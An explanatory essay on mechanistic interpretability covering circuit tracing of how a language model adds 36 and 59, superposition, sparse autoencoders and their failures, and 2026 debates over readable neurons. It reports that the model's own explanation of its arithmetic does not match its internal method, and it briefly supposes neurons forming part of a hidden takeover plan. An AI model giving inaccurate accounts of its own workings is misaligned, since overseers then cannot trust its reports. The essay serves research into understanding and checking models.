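# Why neural network behaviour is hard to explain: the limits of speed, data and evidence

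## What counts as an explanation of a neural network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output, such as the next word or a label, through a long series of multiplications and additions. An automatic procedure called training sets the numbers used in those multiplications. It runs the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the output. Engineers choose the shape of the network, the examples and the training rule, but they don't design how the resulting network works. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people "specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Their paper surveys mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a network's internal workings produce its behaviour.

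Barez and colleagues trace attempts to look inside neural networks to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network could learn units with a readable meaning. In 2014 Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus found that the early layers of an image-classifying network detected edges, while deeper layers responded to more complex patterns. Most current work concerns language models, which are far larger. People who have the files for any of these networks can inspect everything inside it, but they can seldom explain how it produces a given behaviour.

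### The parts of a network

The numbers that training sets are the network's parameters. Most of them act as connection strengths between neurons, the small computing units of the network. A neuron takes in a list of numbers x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each by a parameter w, adds up the products along with one further parameter b, and passes the total through a simple fixed function f, often one that turns negative totals into zero:

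a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result, a, is the neuron's activation on that input. The parameters are fixed after training, but the activations change with every input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer uses the output of earlier layers. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per neuron.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. The common design, the transformer, has two main components. Layers of neurons process the information at each token position separately, and attention layers move information between positions (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). An attention layer contains several attention heads. Each head computes how strongly a position should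 draw on each earlier one, then brings a processed version of the information there to the current position. For example, in a sentence about the capital of France, a head might bring information from the word "France" to the position where the answer has to appear.

Anyone with the file of parameters can read all of this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that such access is unusual for a science. Measurements are exact, experiments repeat perfectly, and a researcher can alter any number at any step, as if a physicist could measure and move every atom at will. To clarify what is missing, they use a distinction from David Marr, who studied vision and described information-processing machines at three levels: the goal of the computation, the algorithm that achieves it, and the physical implementation of that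 algorithm. People know a neural network's implementation completely but usually do not know its algorithm.

A full list of a neural network's calculations leaves out no step, but it is too long to serve as an explanation. A language model performs billions of computations for every word it writes, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). No person can follow a list that long or use it to predict what the model will do with a sentence nobody has tried. Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression. In their view, an explanation picks out regularities, so it takes less space than the facts it accounts for. Being shorter is not enough, however, since a zip file is shorter than the document inside it but no easier to understand.

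### Two kinds of explanation

A mechanistic explanation is an account of which internal parts of a network produce a behaviour and how, and researchers can test it by changing those parts. Its two standards are faithfulness, which is how closely the account matches what the network computes, and coverage, which is the share of the computation, or of the inputs, that it accounts for. An account can match the network's outputs without being faithful, because two different procedures can produce the same answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore reserve the term "explanatory faithfulness" for accounts whose intermediate steps agree with the network's own at each layer.

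An intuitive explanation is short and familiar enough for a person to hold in mind and use to predict a network's behaviour. An example is "The model turns down requests that sound dangerous". It names no part of the network, and its quality depends on how often someone relying on it predicts correctly. Philosophers of science similarly distinguish ontic explanations, which consist of things that exist in the system, from epistemic ones, which may idealise freely so long as they make the system easier to understand or predict. Only ontic explanations count as mechanistic interpretability on Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition.

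These standards can conflict. The full set of parameters is faithful and complete, but it doesn't help a person predict what the network will do. A rule of thumb may predict well for months without describing anything that happens inside the network. Each detail that improves the coverage of a mechanistic account also makes it harder to hold in mind.

Mechanistic accounts need terms for a network's parts. The usual unit is the feature, a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this number ends in 6". Researchers often take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations, where moving further along the direction means the property is more strongly present. A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour.

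To check such a proposal, researchers interfere with the network. In ablation, they replace a part's activation with a neutral value, such as zero or its average, and see what the network can no longer do. In activation patching, they copy an activation from one run of the network into another to test whether it carries the information they expect. Lindsey and colleagues ran a test similar to activation patching on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial language model made by Anthropic. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers suppressed the features for Texas and switched on features for California, which they had found by running the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. The model then answered "Sacramento". An intermediate step about the state evidently plays a part in the answer, which would be hard to explain if the model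 had memorised the sentence.

### A worked example: 36 + 59

The same model can add two-digit numbers without writing out any steps. Lindsey and colleagues, and a companion study, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), used attribution graphs, which chart how features influence one another on a given input, to study how the model adds 36 and 59. They found that it used neither a very large memorised addition table nor the method people learn at school, which were the two obvious guesses.

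The model computes 36 + 59 along several paths at once. One path estimates the sum's rough size. Features that respond to numbers near 36 and near 59 feed a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds a feature for "the sum is near 92". Another path uses only the final digits. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" feed a feature for that pair, which feeds "the sum ends in 5". The paths combine to make the model output 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. The fuller account in Ameisen and colleagues includes a third path, of intermediate precision, which shorter accounts omit.

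The features for pairs of digits work like entries in a small memorised table, and there is a mathematical reason for the model to need some step of this kind. Before the function f comes in, a feature merely adds up a contribution from each of the two numbers. Call the total for a pair of numbers T. It follows that

T(1,4) + T(2,3) = T(1,3) + T(2,4)

because both sides contain the same four contributions. Suppose that a feature for "the sum is 5" could read the two numbers directly and become active whenever T is positive. It would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, which makes the left side positive. Then at least one term on the right must be positive too, and the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or for 2 + 4, where the sum is not 5. So the model cannot get from the two numbers to their sum in a single step of this sort, and the table entries are the step between.

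Ameisen and colleagues then tested the account by setting each group of features to the negative of its original activation, a harsher change than ablation. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disabled the last-digit path but left the estimate of size mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features did the reverse. This independence is the best evidence that the model does not add in columns, because in column addition the tens digit depends on the carry from the units. The altered answers are weaker evidence. With the 6 suppressed, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place, but column addition would also give 98 if someone misread 36 as 39. With the 9 suppressed, the same reasoning would lead us to expect 6 + 6 and an answer of 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading much into such numbers.

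Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had reached 95. Its answer described adding the ones to make 15, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. They traced how the model computed 95 in this longer conversation too and found the same features as before, so its method had not changed. They interpret this to mean that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, but learned to do arithmetic by being trained directly to get the next token right.

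The model's reply is a decent intuitive explanation. It is short and familiar, and it predicts the right answer to any sum the model gets right. It also correctly includes the memorised fact that 6 and 9 give a final 5. But it is false as a description of what happened inside the model, because it includes a carry that the researchers did not find and omits the estimate of size. It would also mislead anyone trying to predict the model's mistakes. A person who adds in columns and forgets the carry gets 85. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for the pair 6 and 9, the model's answers spread over a range of about five, as one would expect if it had the estimate of size but not the last digit.

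The traced account is mechanistic, but it has different gaps. It takes the behaviour of the attention heads as given, so it follows the information that moves from the two numbers to the position of the answer without explaining why the model moved it there. It also leaves the 91 unexplained. The published diagrams omit features that Ameisen and colleagues consider necessary but dull, such as one that registers that the text is a maths problem. The researchers traced the computation in a more readable substitute that reproduces the model imperfectly, then ran their tests on the original.

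"It estimates the size and separately works out the last digit" is itself an intuitive explanation, made by condensing the mechanistic one. It leaves out the middle path and all the detail, but a person can remember it, and it is right about the main division of labour. An intuitive explanation can be true, but it needs to be checked against the mechanism, which in this case took a research team.

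### Whether there is an explanation to find

The addition study assumes that a network has a method which outsiders can recover. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this assumption, which they call the Explanatory View. They argue that a network that handles examples it has never seen must have learned regularities in its training data, and that the internal structure capturing those regularities is already an implicit explanation of the network's behaviour. On this view, the researcher's job is to extract that explanation rather than invent a plausible story that fits the outputs. They accept that some of the extracted explanations will be dull or untidy, because networks also memorise answers and rely on collections of faulty shortcuts.

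Extraction only helps if people can understand what they extract. The argument here rests on a conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. Its strong form holds that humans can understand everything important for the behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems; its weak form holds that they can understand most of it. The conjecture would fail if networks relied heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which matter to the computation but which no amount of effort or translation could convey to a person. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the field needs at least the weak form, but they say they offer no arguments for its truth, and they leave the definition of the relevant class of systems to later work.

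The 36 + 59 case only modestly supports the conjecture. People already had the concepts of approximate size and final digit, so the study did not have to translate unfamiliar ones. The case was also selected from the successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The other three quarters may involve alien concepts or may be beyond the present tools, and we cannot tell which from this figure.

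### Limits of speed, data and evidence

Even if the conjecture is true, people have to find explanations under practical constraints. One constraint is speed, because each explanation takes computing time and human work while models keep changing. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that understanding the circuits for a single prompt took a few hours of human effort, even when the prompt was only tens of words long. The studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared five months after the model's release.

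The limit of data is that an explanation may cover only the inputs researchers drew it from. To see what each addition feature does, Ameisen and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and their charts describe the features completely within that range. But Lindsey and colleagues found the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" active in a list of academic references, where one entry cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume, gives 1995, and the feature helped the model predict that date. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the prediction changed to 1998. Someone who had studied only sums would have described the feature accurately for sums without knowing that it also helps to date journal articles.

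The limit of evidence is a limit on what tests can establish, however much time and data are available. If ablating a part changes the answer, the part made some difference on that input. That result alone does not show what the part contributes, and a rival account of the network might have predicted the same change, just as column addition with a misread digit predicts 98.

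## Why a network's parts do not match human concepts

In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues published *Zoom In*, a study of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. They hoped to explain the network by working out what each neuron detects and how the neurons connect. In the early layers this often worked, because many neurons there respond to one simple thing, such as a curve. Deeper in the network they found neurons like 4e:55, which responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, according to a description quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

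Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to interpret even for someone who can see every activation. When neuron 4e:55 is active, an observer cannot tell whether the picture contains a cat or a car, or how a later neuron uses the signal. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes such neurons as a roadblock for the original project. Because of these neurons, the researchers who traced 36 + 59 described the computation with features instead of neurons. They found these features with a relative of the sparse autoencoder, which was developed from a theory about why neurons are polysemantic.

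### Five features in two dimensions

The theory starts from a shortage of neurons. A network with 1,000 neurons and one concept per neuron could represent at most 1,000 concepts. In practice it would manage far fewer, as Astral Codex Ten points out, because recognising dogs well also takes neurons for things like a dog's face. A network could represent many more if each concept corresponded to a combination of neurons. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has neurons, as overlapping directions in the space of activations.

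Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied the idea in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), using networks small enough to work through by hand. Such a network has to pass a list of numbers through a bottleneck and rebuild it on the other side. In one case the input x is a list of five numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. A grid of parameters W, with two rows and five columns, turns these into two numbers, Wx. The same grid turned on its side, Wᵀ, expands the two numbers back into five. The network then adds a fixed adjustment b to each number and applies ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

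x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Training adjusts W and b so that the output x′ comes as close as possible to x.

Each column of W is an arrow in a plane, pointing in the direction in which the network stores one feature. The product WᵀW gives the overlap between each pair of arrows. For two arrows of length 1, the overlap is the cosine of the angle between them, which is zero at a right angle. A plane has room for only two arrows at right angles to each other, so a network that avoided all overlap would store two features and drop the other three. When features are rarely active, training instead spreads the five arrows evenly, like lines from the centre of a regular pentagon to its corners, with 72° between neighbours.

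Suppose the arrows have length 1 and only the first feature is active, at strength 1. Since cos 72° is 0.31 and cos 144° is −0.81, the five numbers in WᵀWx are

1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31

The two values of 0.31 are interference, a false signal for the neighbouring features. ReLU turns negative values into zero, so setting b to −0.31 removes the interference too. That leaves 0.69 for the first feature and zero for the rest. Making the arrows slightly longer and adjusting b to match raises the 0.69 to 1. Two dimensions can therefore carry five features without error if each feature is either off or fully on and only one is on at a time.

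The arrangement fails when certain features are active together. If the first and third features are both at strength 1, their arrows partly cancel, and the sum points along the second arrow. Before the adjustment, the first and third features get 0.19 each and the second gets 0.62. After it, only the second feature remains, even though it was absent from the input and the other two were present. Astral Codex Ten gives an everyday example, in which a network that represents "dog" and "heart" at once might treat the combination as "apple".

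Superposition works well only when features seldom coincide. If each of the five features is active on 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on about one input in 1,000. A network that stored two features perfectly and ignored the other three would make a mistake on about 3% of inputs, which is thirty times as many. If each feature were active half the time, two or more would coincide on 81% of inputs, and the pentagon would work poorly. Many concepts are rare enough that they seldom coincide. For example, few sentences mention volcanoes, and fewer mention both volcanoes and tax law.

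In the pentagon, superposition makes the neurons polysemantic. If the first feature's arrow lies along the first of the two middle neurons, that neuron's activation is 1 for that feature, 0.31 for two others and −0.81 for the remaining two. But a network can have polysemantic neurons without superposition, as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses, citing a glossary by Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind. For example, in a network with two neurons and two features, the features' arrows could be at right angles to each other but at 45° to the neurons. Each neuron would then respond to both features, although the features do not overlap and the network has as many neurons as features.

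The toy network came with a known list of features, which no real network has, and this gap in the argument became important later. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the best validation of their toy models was that they matched what researchers observe about polysemantic neurons. If those observations have another explanation, there is weaker evidence that real networks resemble the toy network's pentagon.

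### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a network stores features as overlapping directions, researchers have to find the directions without knowing the features in advance. To attempt this for one layer, they use a second network called a sparse autoencoder. They run the original network on a large collection of text or images and record the layer's activations. Each record is a list of numbers, a, with one per neuron. The autoencoder processes each list in two steps.

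The encoder turns a into a much longer list, z, with m entries. Every entry has its own direction e and offset c, and its value depends on how strongly a points in that direction:

zᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · a + cᵢ)

The decoder then tries to rebuild a from the list. It has a direction d of length 1 for each entry, and it adds these directions together in the proportions that z gives, along with a fixed offset b:

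â = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ + b

Training adjusts all these directions and offsets to make the following total as small as possible:

loss = |a − â|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second is the sparsity penalty, and researchers choose its weight, λ. The penalty is necessary because the list has more entries than there are neurons, so countless combinations of entries could rebuild the activations a equally well. Most of them would use hundreds of entries at once and mean nothing to a person. The penalty favours combinations in which nearly every entry is zero. The length of each d is fixed at 1 because training could otherwise reduce the penalty just by shrinking every z and lengthening every d.

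After training, researchers look at the inputs that give an entry its highest values and label the entry based on them, for example "this text is in French". In the pentagon example, a successful autoencoder would take in the values of the two polysemantic neurons and return five entries, one for each arrow.

*From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) gives theoretical reasons to expect that the features mixed together inside a network can be separated. According to a result from identifiability theory, networks trained to classify inputs recover the underlying features of their data up to a linear transformation, which means that the features are all present but combined in weighted sums. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of numbers from a few measurements when most of the numbers are zero, offers a way to separate them. The paper's last step is to measure whether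 the extracted features match concepts that people recognise, which the mathematics does not guarantee.

Sparse autoencoders gave good early results. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports that they could separate some of the network's polysemantic neurons into more specific features. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers had used sparse autoencoders to extract features from models with billions of parameters.

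### Where the extracted features go wrong

The features leave out part of the activations, and the sparsity penalty makes some of this error unavoidable. Suppose a feature has true strength t and overlaps with no other. If the autoencoder gives it the value z, the training loss is (t − z)² + λz, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. This is lowest when z = t − λ/2, so the autoencoder understates the feature by λ/2, and it gives a value of zero to any feature weaker than that. Some later designs cap the number of active features instead of penalising the sum of their values. This avoids the understatement but still drops any features beyond the cap.

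*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* argues that the usual scores can make this residue look smaller than it is. To test an autoencoder, researchers replace the model's real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how much the model's loss rises. The loss is higher when the model gives less probability to the correct next token. Bushnaq writes that an increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, although both are 0.5. An autoencoder that captured only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, might raise the loss by a small fraction of a unit.

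He considers "loss recovered" the more misleading of the two common scores. It compares the damage done by the reconstruction with the damage done by removing the layer's activations altogether, which usually wrecks the model. Suppose the loss is 3.0 for the intact model, 3.3 with the reconstruction and 10 with the activations removed. The autoencoder then scores 96%, yet the model typically gives the correct token about a quarter less probability than before. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* quotes a warning from Olah, who now heads interpretability research at Anthropic, that a large fraction of what is inside networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter".

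The features that an autoencoder finds may not be the ones in the network. Suppose a language model has one direction for "dog" and another, at right angles to it, for "spaniel". A text about spaniels activates both at strength 1. An autoencoder with an entry for each would incur a penalty of 2λ on this text. It could reduce the penalty by replacing the spaniel entry with one that points halfway between the two directions. This combined entry needs a strength of √2, or about 1.41, so the penalty drops to about 1.41λ and the reconstruction is just as accurate.

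The "dog" entry now stays at zero whenever the dog is a spaniel, even though the network's own dog direction is active. Researchers call this feature absorption, because the specific feature has taken over cases that belong to the general one. It is hard to notice because someone who labels the general entry from its strongest examples will see terriers and poodles and reasonably conclude that it detects dogs. If an entry for fraudulent requests had the same gap, an alarm based on it would always miss one kind of fraud.

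With a longer list, terriers and poodles can each get a combined entry too, until no general entry for dogs remains. One concept has then split into several features. Feature splitting and absorption both lower the loss, so longer training does not remove them. The number of features an autoencoder finds also depends partly on the list length the researchers chose. Barez and colleagues include splitting and absorption among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, along with duplicated features and "dead" ones that never become active.

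All of this depends on features being straight directions, but some concepts have a different shape inside networks. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* collects examples from several research groups. Days of the week and months lie on circular loops, years on a smooth curve, and colours on surfaces arranged by hue, saturation and lightness. No direction on a loop can mean "more Tuesday", because moving further that way leaves the loop. An autoencoder can give each day its own entry, and all seven may be accurate, but the list doesn't show that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday. If the model works out "three days after Tuesday" by moving around the loop, a description in terms of seven separate features leaves out the structure it uses for the calculation. Years are even harder to describe this way, because a smooth curve has no obvious division into separate pieces.

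Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how sparse autoencoders had lost much of their reputation by 2024 and 2025 because of these problems. A feature that researchers had labelled "God" might be active on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and even on text with no logical connection to God. When researchers used features for practical jobs such as detecting lies, they generally did no better than with simpler methods. Training a sparse autoencoder for a large model also takes a lot of computing power, and separate training runs can produce different lists of features. Researchers have even extracted readable features from networks with random parameters.

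### The cat-and-car neuron reconsidered

In 2026 several researchers went back to analysing individual neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons give as sparse a description of a language model as sparse autoencoders do, meaning that the description needs as few parts. They also built a method that traces circuits directly through the neurons. Their result does not show whether a person can tell what those neurons mean.

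Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, made a stronger claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (15 October 2026). He argued that he and his colleagues had misread the evidence in 2020, that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, and that a network's own neurons are readable enough to study without untangling them first.

His best-known example is neuron 4e:55. He looked again at the images that activate it for a single feature they might share, and proposed a V shape, which appears in a cat's pointed face and in the front of a car seen at an angle. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that foxes' faces activate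 it, while a dobermann's face and a snail's shell do not.

These further cases matter because almost any two objects share some property, so a description invented after looking at cats and cars could fit them by luck. A description that also covers pool tables and excludes snails is less likely to be a lucky fit, and the evidence would be stronger still if Cammarata had written down his predictions before looking. The V shape also has to account for the cat legs in the 2020 description. Head Topics reports that a revision of the essay on 30 October clarifies that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape. The new description therefore explains the old one more than it refutes it, but this neuron alone still cannot show whether a picture contains a cat.

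Cammarata thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron that detects one thing comes to detect related things as training continues. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well call its meanings unrelated. Superposition, by contrast, would group features because they rarely occur together, whatever they mean.

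Some of the mixtures Cammarata examined looked arbitrary only because the observer did not understand the inputs. In a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in a 2026 blog post on the essay, Cammarata describes a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. He found the connection when he decoded the addresses, which contained "pr" words, and translated the Bengali, which led him to "pr" again.

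The retraining experiments are better evidence than the individual neurons, because the two theories predict different results for them. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata reports that when he added later architectural improvements, without changing the network's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons forces unrelated features to share them, this mixing should be worst in the smallest networks. He found instead that the neurons in those networks represented broader concepts, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each kind.

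If others can replicate this result, it counts against superposition as the reason InceptionV1's parts do not match human concepts. The result is consistent with the mathematics of the toy model, in which a network without room for every feature may overlap features or drop some. It also does not settle the question for language models, which have to handle a much wider range of concepts.

Cammarata also withdraws the circuit that *Zoom In* presented as an observed case of superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. He now reports that no later neuron uses the combination, and he knows of no other published circuit in which one does. The success of sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1 is not evidence for the older view, because an autoencoder with a long enough list of features could separate a V-shape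 neuron into cats and cars for the same reason that it separates dogs into breeds, whether or not the original grouping made sense.

### What the percentages count

Much of the attention to the essay came from a contrast between two numbers. In 2023, about 1.7% of a language model's neurons were judged interpretable in a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI. He now estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in Qwen3-32B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2–4%. Hindustan Times reports a third figure, about 70%, for the model in the 2023 project, but the three figures measure different things.

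| Figure | Model | What it counts | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% (2023) | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | A description written by GPT-4 passes the project's most generous test |
| 70% (2026) | GPT-2 XL | A random sample of 500 neurons | The neuron has one main meaning |
| 90% (2026) | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles, in preliminary audits | The pole has one main job, often with small related offshoots |

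The 2023 figure depended heavily on the test. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that just over 1,000 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, a level at which the description accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activity. That is 0.3% of the total, whereas 1.7% would be about 5,200 neurons. The score also depended on how well GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, and OpenAI noted that people wrote better ones. A low score could mean that a neuron responded to a mix of unrelated things or that GPT-4 had described it poorly.

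The 70% figure comes from the same model, whose parameters have not changed since 2023. Sampling error cannot explain much of the rise from 1.7%, because a random sample of 500 neurons would normally put the estimate within about four percentage points of the figure for the whole model. Nearly all of the rise must therefore come from better tools and a different standard. It is unclear how much of it reflects improved understanding and how much reflects a more lenient definition.

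The unit being counted also changes between the 70% and 90% figures, from neurons to poles, which are the positive and negative ends of a neuron's range. A neuron in GPT-2 XL passes its total through a function that cuts off nearly everything below zero, so only high activations carry much signal. A neuron in Qwen3-32B multiplies two weighted sums together, so its result can be strongly negative or strongly positive, and each pole can have its own meaning. Counting poles affects the percentage because, if every neuron had one job at its positive end and an unrelated job at its negative end, every pole would have one job but no neuron would. Mowshowitz, who thinks well of the essay, also warns that the change from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like improvement.

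Cammarata acknowledges in a note that his percentages also depend on how far weak activations are counted. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* is weakly active for stories of other voyages and for steam engines. Counting only strong activations will tend to give one meaning per neuron, possibly even in a network that uses superposition. In the pentagon, a neuron lying along one arrow has an activation of 1 for its own feature and 0.31 for each neighbour, so an audit that ignored anything below a third of the maximum would record only one feature among its positive activations. Cammarata says that when he includes weak activations, he mostly finds additional meanings that are related, as with the *Titanic*, and seldom unrelated ones. In the sets of neurons he has examined in more detail, he puts the share that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%, though he describes these as relatively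 small samples based on strong activations.

### Replies and later tests

Neel Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. He thinks the essay defines a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. The disagreement is partly about what counts as one meaning. Cammarata would group a neuron's two or three meanings together, on the grounds that they are similar within the network. That may describe the network correctly, but anyone predicting when the neuron will be active still needs to know all of its meanings.

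Nanda also worries that explanations of separate neurons might be incomplete, Hindustan Times reports. A neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks, and labels for the separate neurons would not reveal this. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, not counting larger groups. Cammarata expects the work to get easier over time because each neuron that researchers understand limits what its neighbours could be doing, as in a crossword. He calls the hope that this might be most of what interpretability needs highly speculative.

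According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's account, Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, put the share of the leading models' workings that researchers understand at below 0.01%. His number and Cammarata's 90% could both be true. Knowing that a neuron responds to the *Titanic* is a start, but it does not explain how the network recognises it or what later layers do with the information. Christopher Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and thought it made none of the underlying problems easier.

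Cammarata's employer, Goodfire, sells interpretability, and IBTimes UK reports that its valuation reached $1.25 billion in February 2026. The essay's message that networks are easier to understand than people feared is good for Goodfire's business. That is a reason to want independent checks, which are difficult so far for the language-model audits. The essay presents its claims as a working hypothesis and promises a technical companion paper with more on the audits, including results for Kimi K3, a model with trillions of parameters. IBTimes UK described that paper as still to come. Mowshowitz notes that Cammarata has also published a follow-up to the online discussion.

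A separate study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), appeared on 23 November. It was done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic and used models whose parameters anyone can download. An active neuron in such a model adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the running total that passes from layer to layer. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts to this total at once. This supports Cammarata's general picture but does not confirm his percentages.

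They also tested whether neurons are useful. They chose neurons by looking at the passages that activated them most and at what they contributed to the output, without training anything or labelling examples. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search or a search for similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods for changing a model's behaviour. Shone and Dunlap also found that models spread facts over many neurons, so even where each neuron is readable, a person looking for a particular fact has to piece it together from several of them.

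## What size costs

Even if every neuron in a language model had one clear meaning, researchers would still have to find out what each neuron means and how the neurons work together. Barez and colleagues warn that as models grow, the gap between what they can do and how well people understand them may widen. The work grows in proportion to the network if researchers study single neurons, but much faster if they study pairs of neurons or look for whole circuits.

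### Counting the parts

GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 48 layers with 6,400 neurons each, or 307,200 neurons in all. Studying each neuron for one minute would take one person 5,120 hours, or about two and a half working years, which a small team could manage. But pairs of neurons matter too, because one part's effect can depend on another, as with the two final digits in the addition example. The model has 47 billion pairs, and studying each for one minute would take one person about 390,000 working years.

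Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each. That makes about 1.64 million neurons, 5.3 times as many as GPT-2 XL has. Spending a minute on each would take nearly 14 working years. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of neurons, so Qwen3-32B has about 1.3 trillion pairs, 28 times as many as GPT-2 XL. The number of possible circuits grows even faster, doubling with every extra neuron, because a circuit can include or leave out each one. For GPT-2 XL, the number of possible circuits has more than 92,000 digits. Qwen3-32B is small compared with an open model like Kimi K3, which has trillions of parameters.

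Most of these pairs and circuits probably have almost no effect on any given behaviour, and a good explanation would leave them out. But it is hard to find the ones that matter without testing all of them.

### Testing parts one at a time or all at once

Activation patching tests parts one at a time. In the Dallas example, a researcher would copy a single neuron's activation from the Oakland sentence, measure how far the answer moves towards "Sacramento", and then do a new run for the next neuron. Testing every neuron in GPT-2 XL at a single position in the sentence takes 307,200 runs. If each run takes a tenth of a second and they happen one after another, that is eight and a half hours, and testing every pair of neurons would take 150 years.

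Attribution patching estimates the effect of every neuron from just three passes through the network. Two are ordinary forward runs, one on each sentence. The third is a backward pass, the procedure that training uses to work out how to adjust the parameters. It starts from the output and calculates, for every activation at once, how steeply the output would rise or fall if that activation changed slightly. If a neuron's activation is a on the first sentence and a′ on the second, then

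estimated effect of patching = (a′ − a) × slope

The estimate can be wrong because the slope describes the effect of small changes, and patching often makes large ones. Suppose a later neuron computes ReLU(a − 2), and a is 1 on the first sentence and 5 on the second. On the first sentence the later neuron outputs 0, and a slight change in a would leave it there, so the slope and the estimated effect are both 0. But patching in the 5 would raise the output to 3. If the 1 is patched into the second sentence instead, the slope is 1 and the estimated effect is −4, while the true effect is −3.

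Researchers can use attribution patching to shortlist neurons and then actually patch each one. This corrects estimates that were too high, but it misses any neuron whose effect was wrongly estimated as zero.

### The price of a feature list

Researchers have to produce a list of features before they can test any of them. *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes more than 400 sparse autoencoders that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 language models. Together they have over 30 million features, though many of these probably overlap. The autoencoders cover every layer of the models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, but only some layers of the model with 27 billion. The researchers trained each autoencoder on between 4 and 16 billion tokens of text.

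Google DeepMind (2024) reports that training Gemma Scope, its set of tools for studying the inner workings of its Gemma 2 models, took more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020. The company puts this at about 15% of the computation used to train Gemma 2 9B, not counting the computation used by the larger model that helped train it. The project also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, roughly as much data as a million copies of English Wikipedia.

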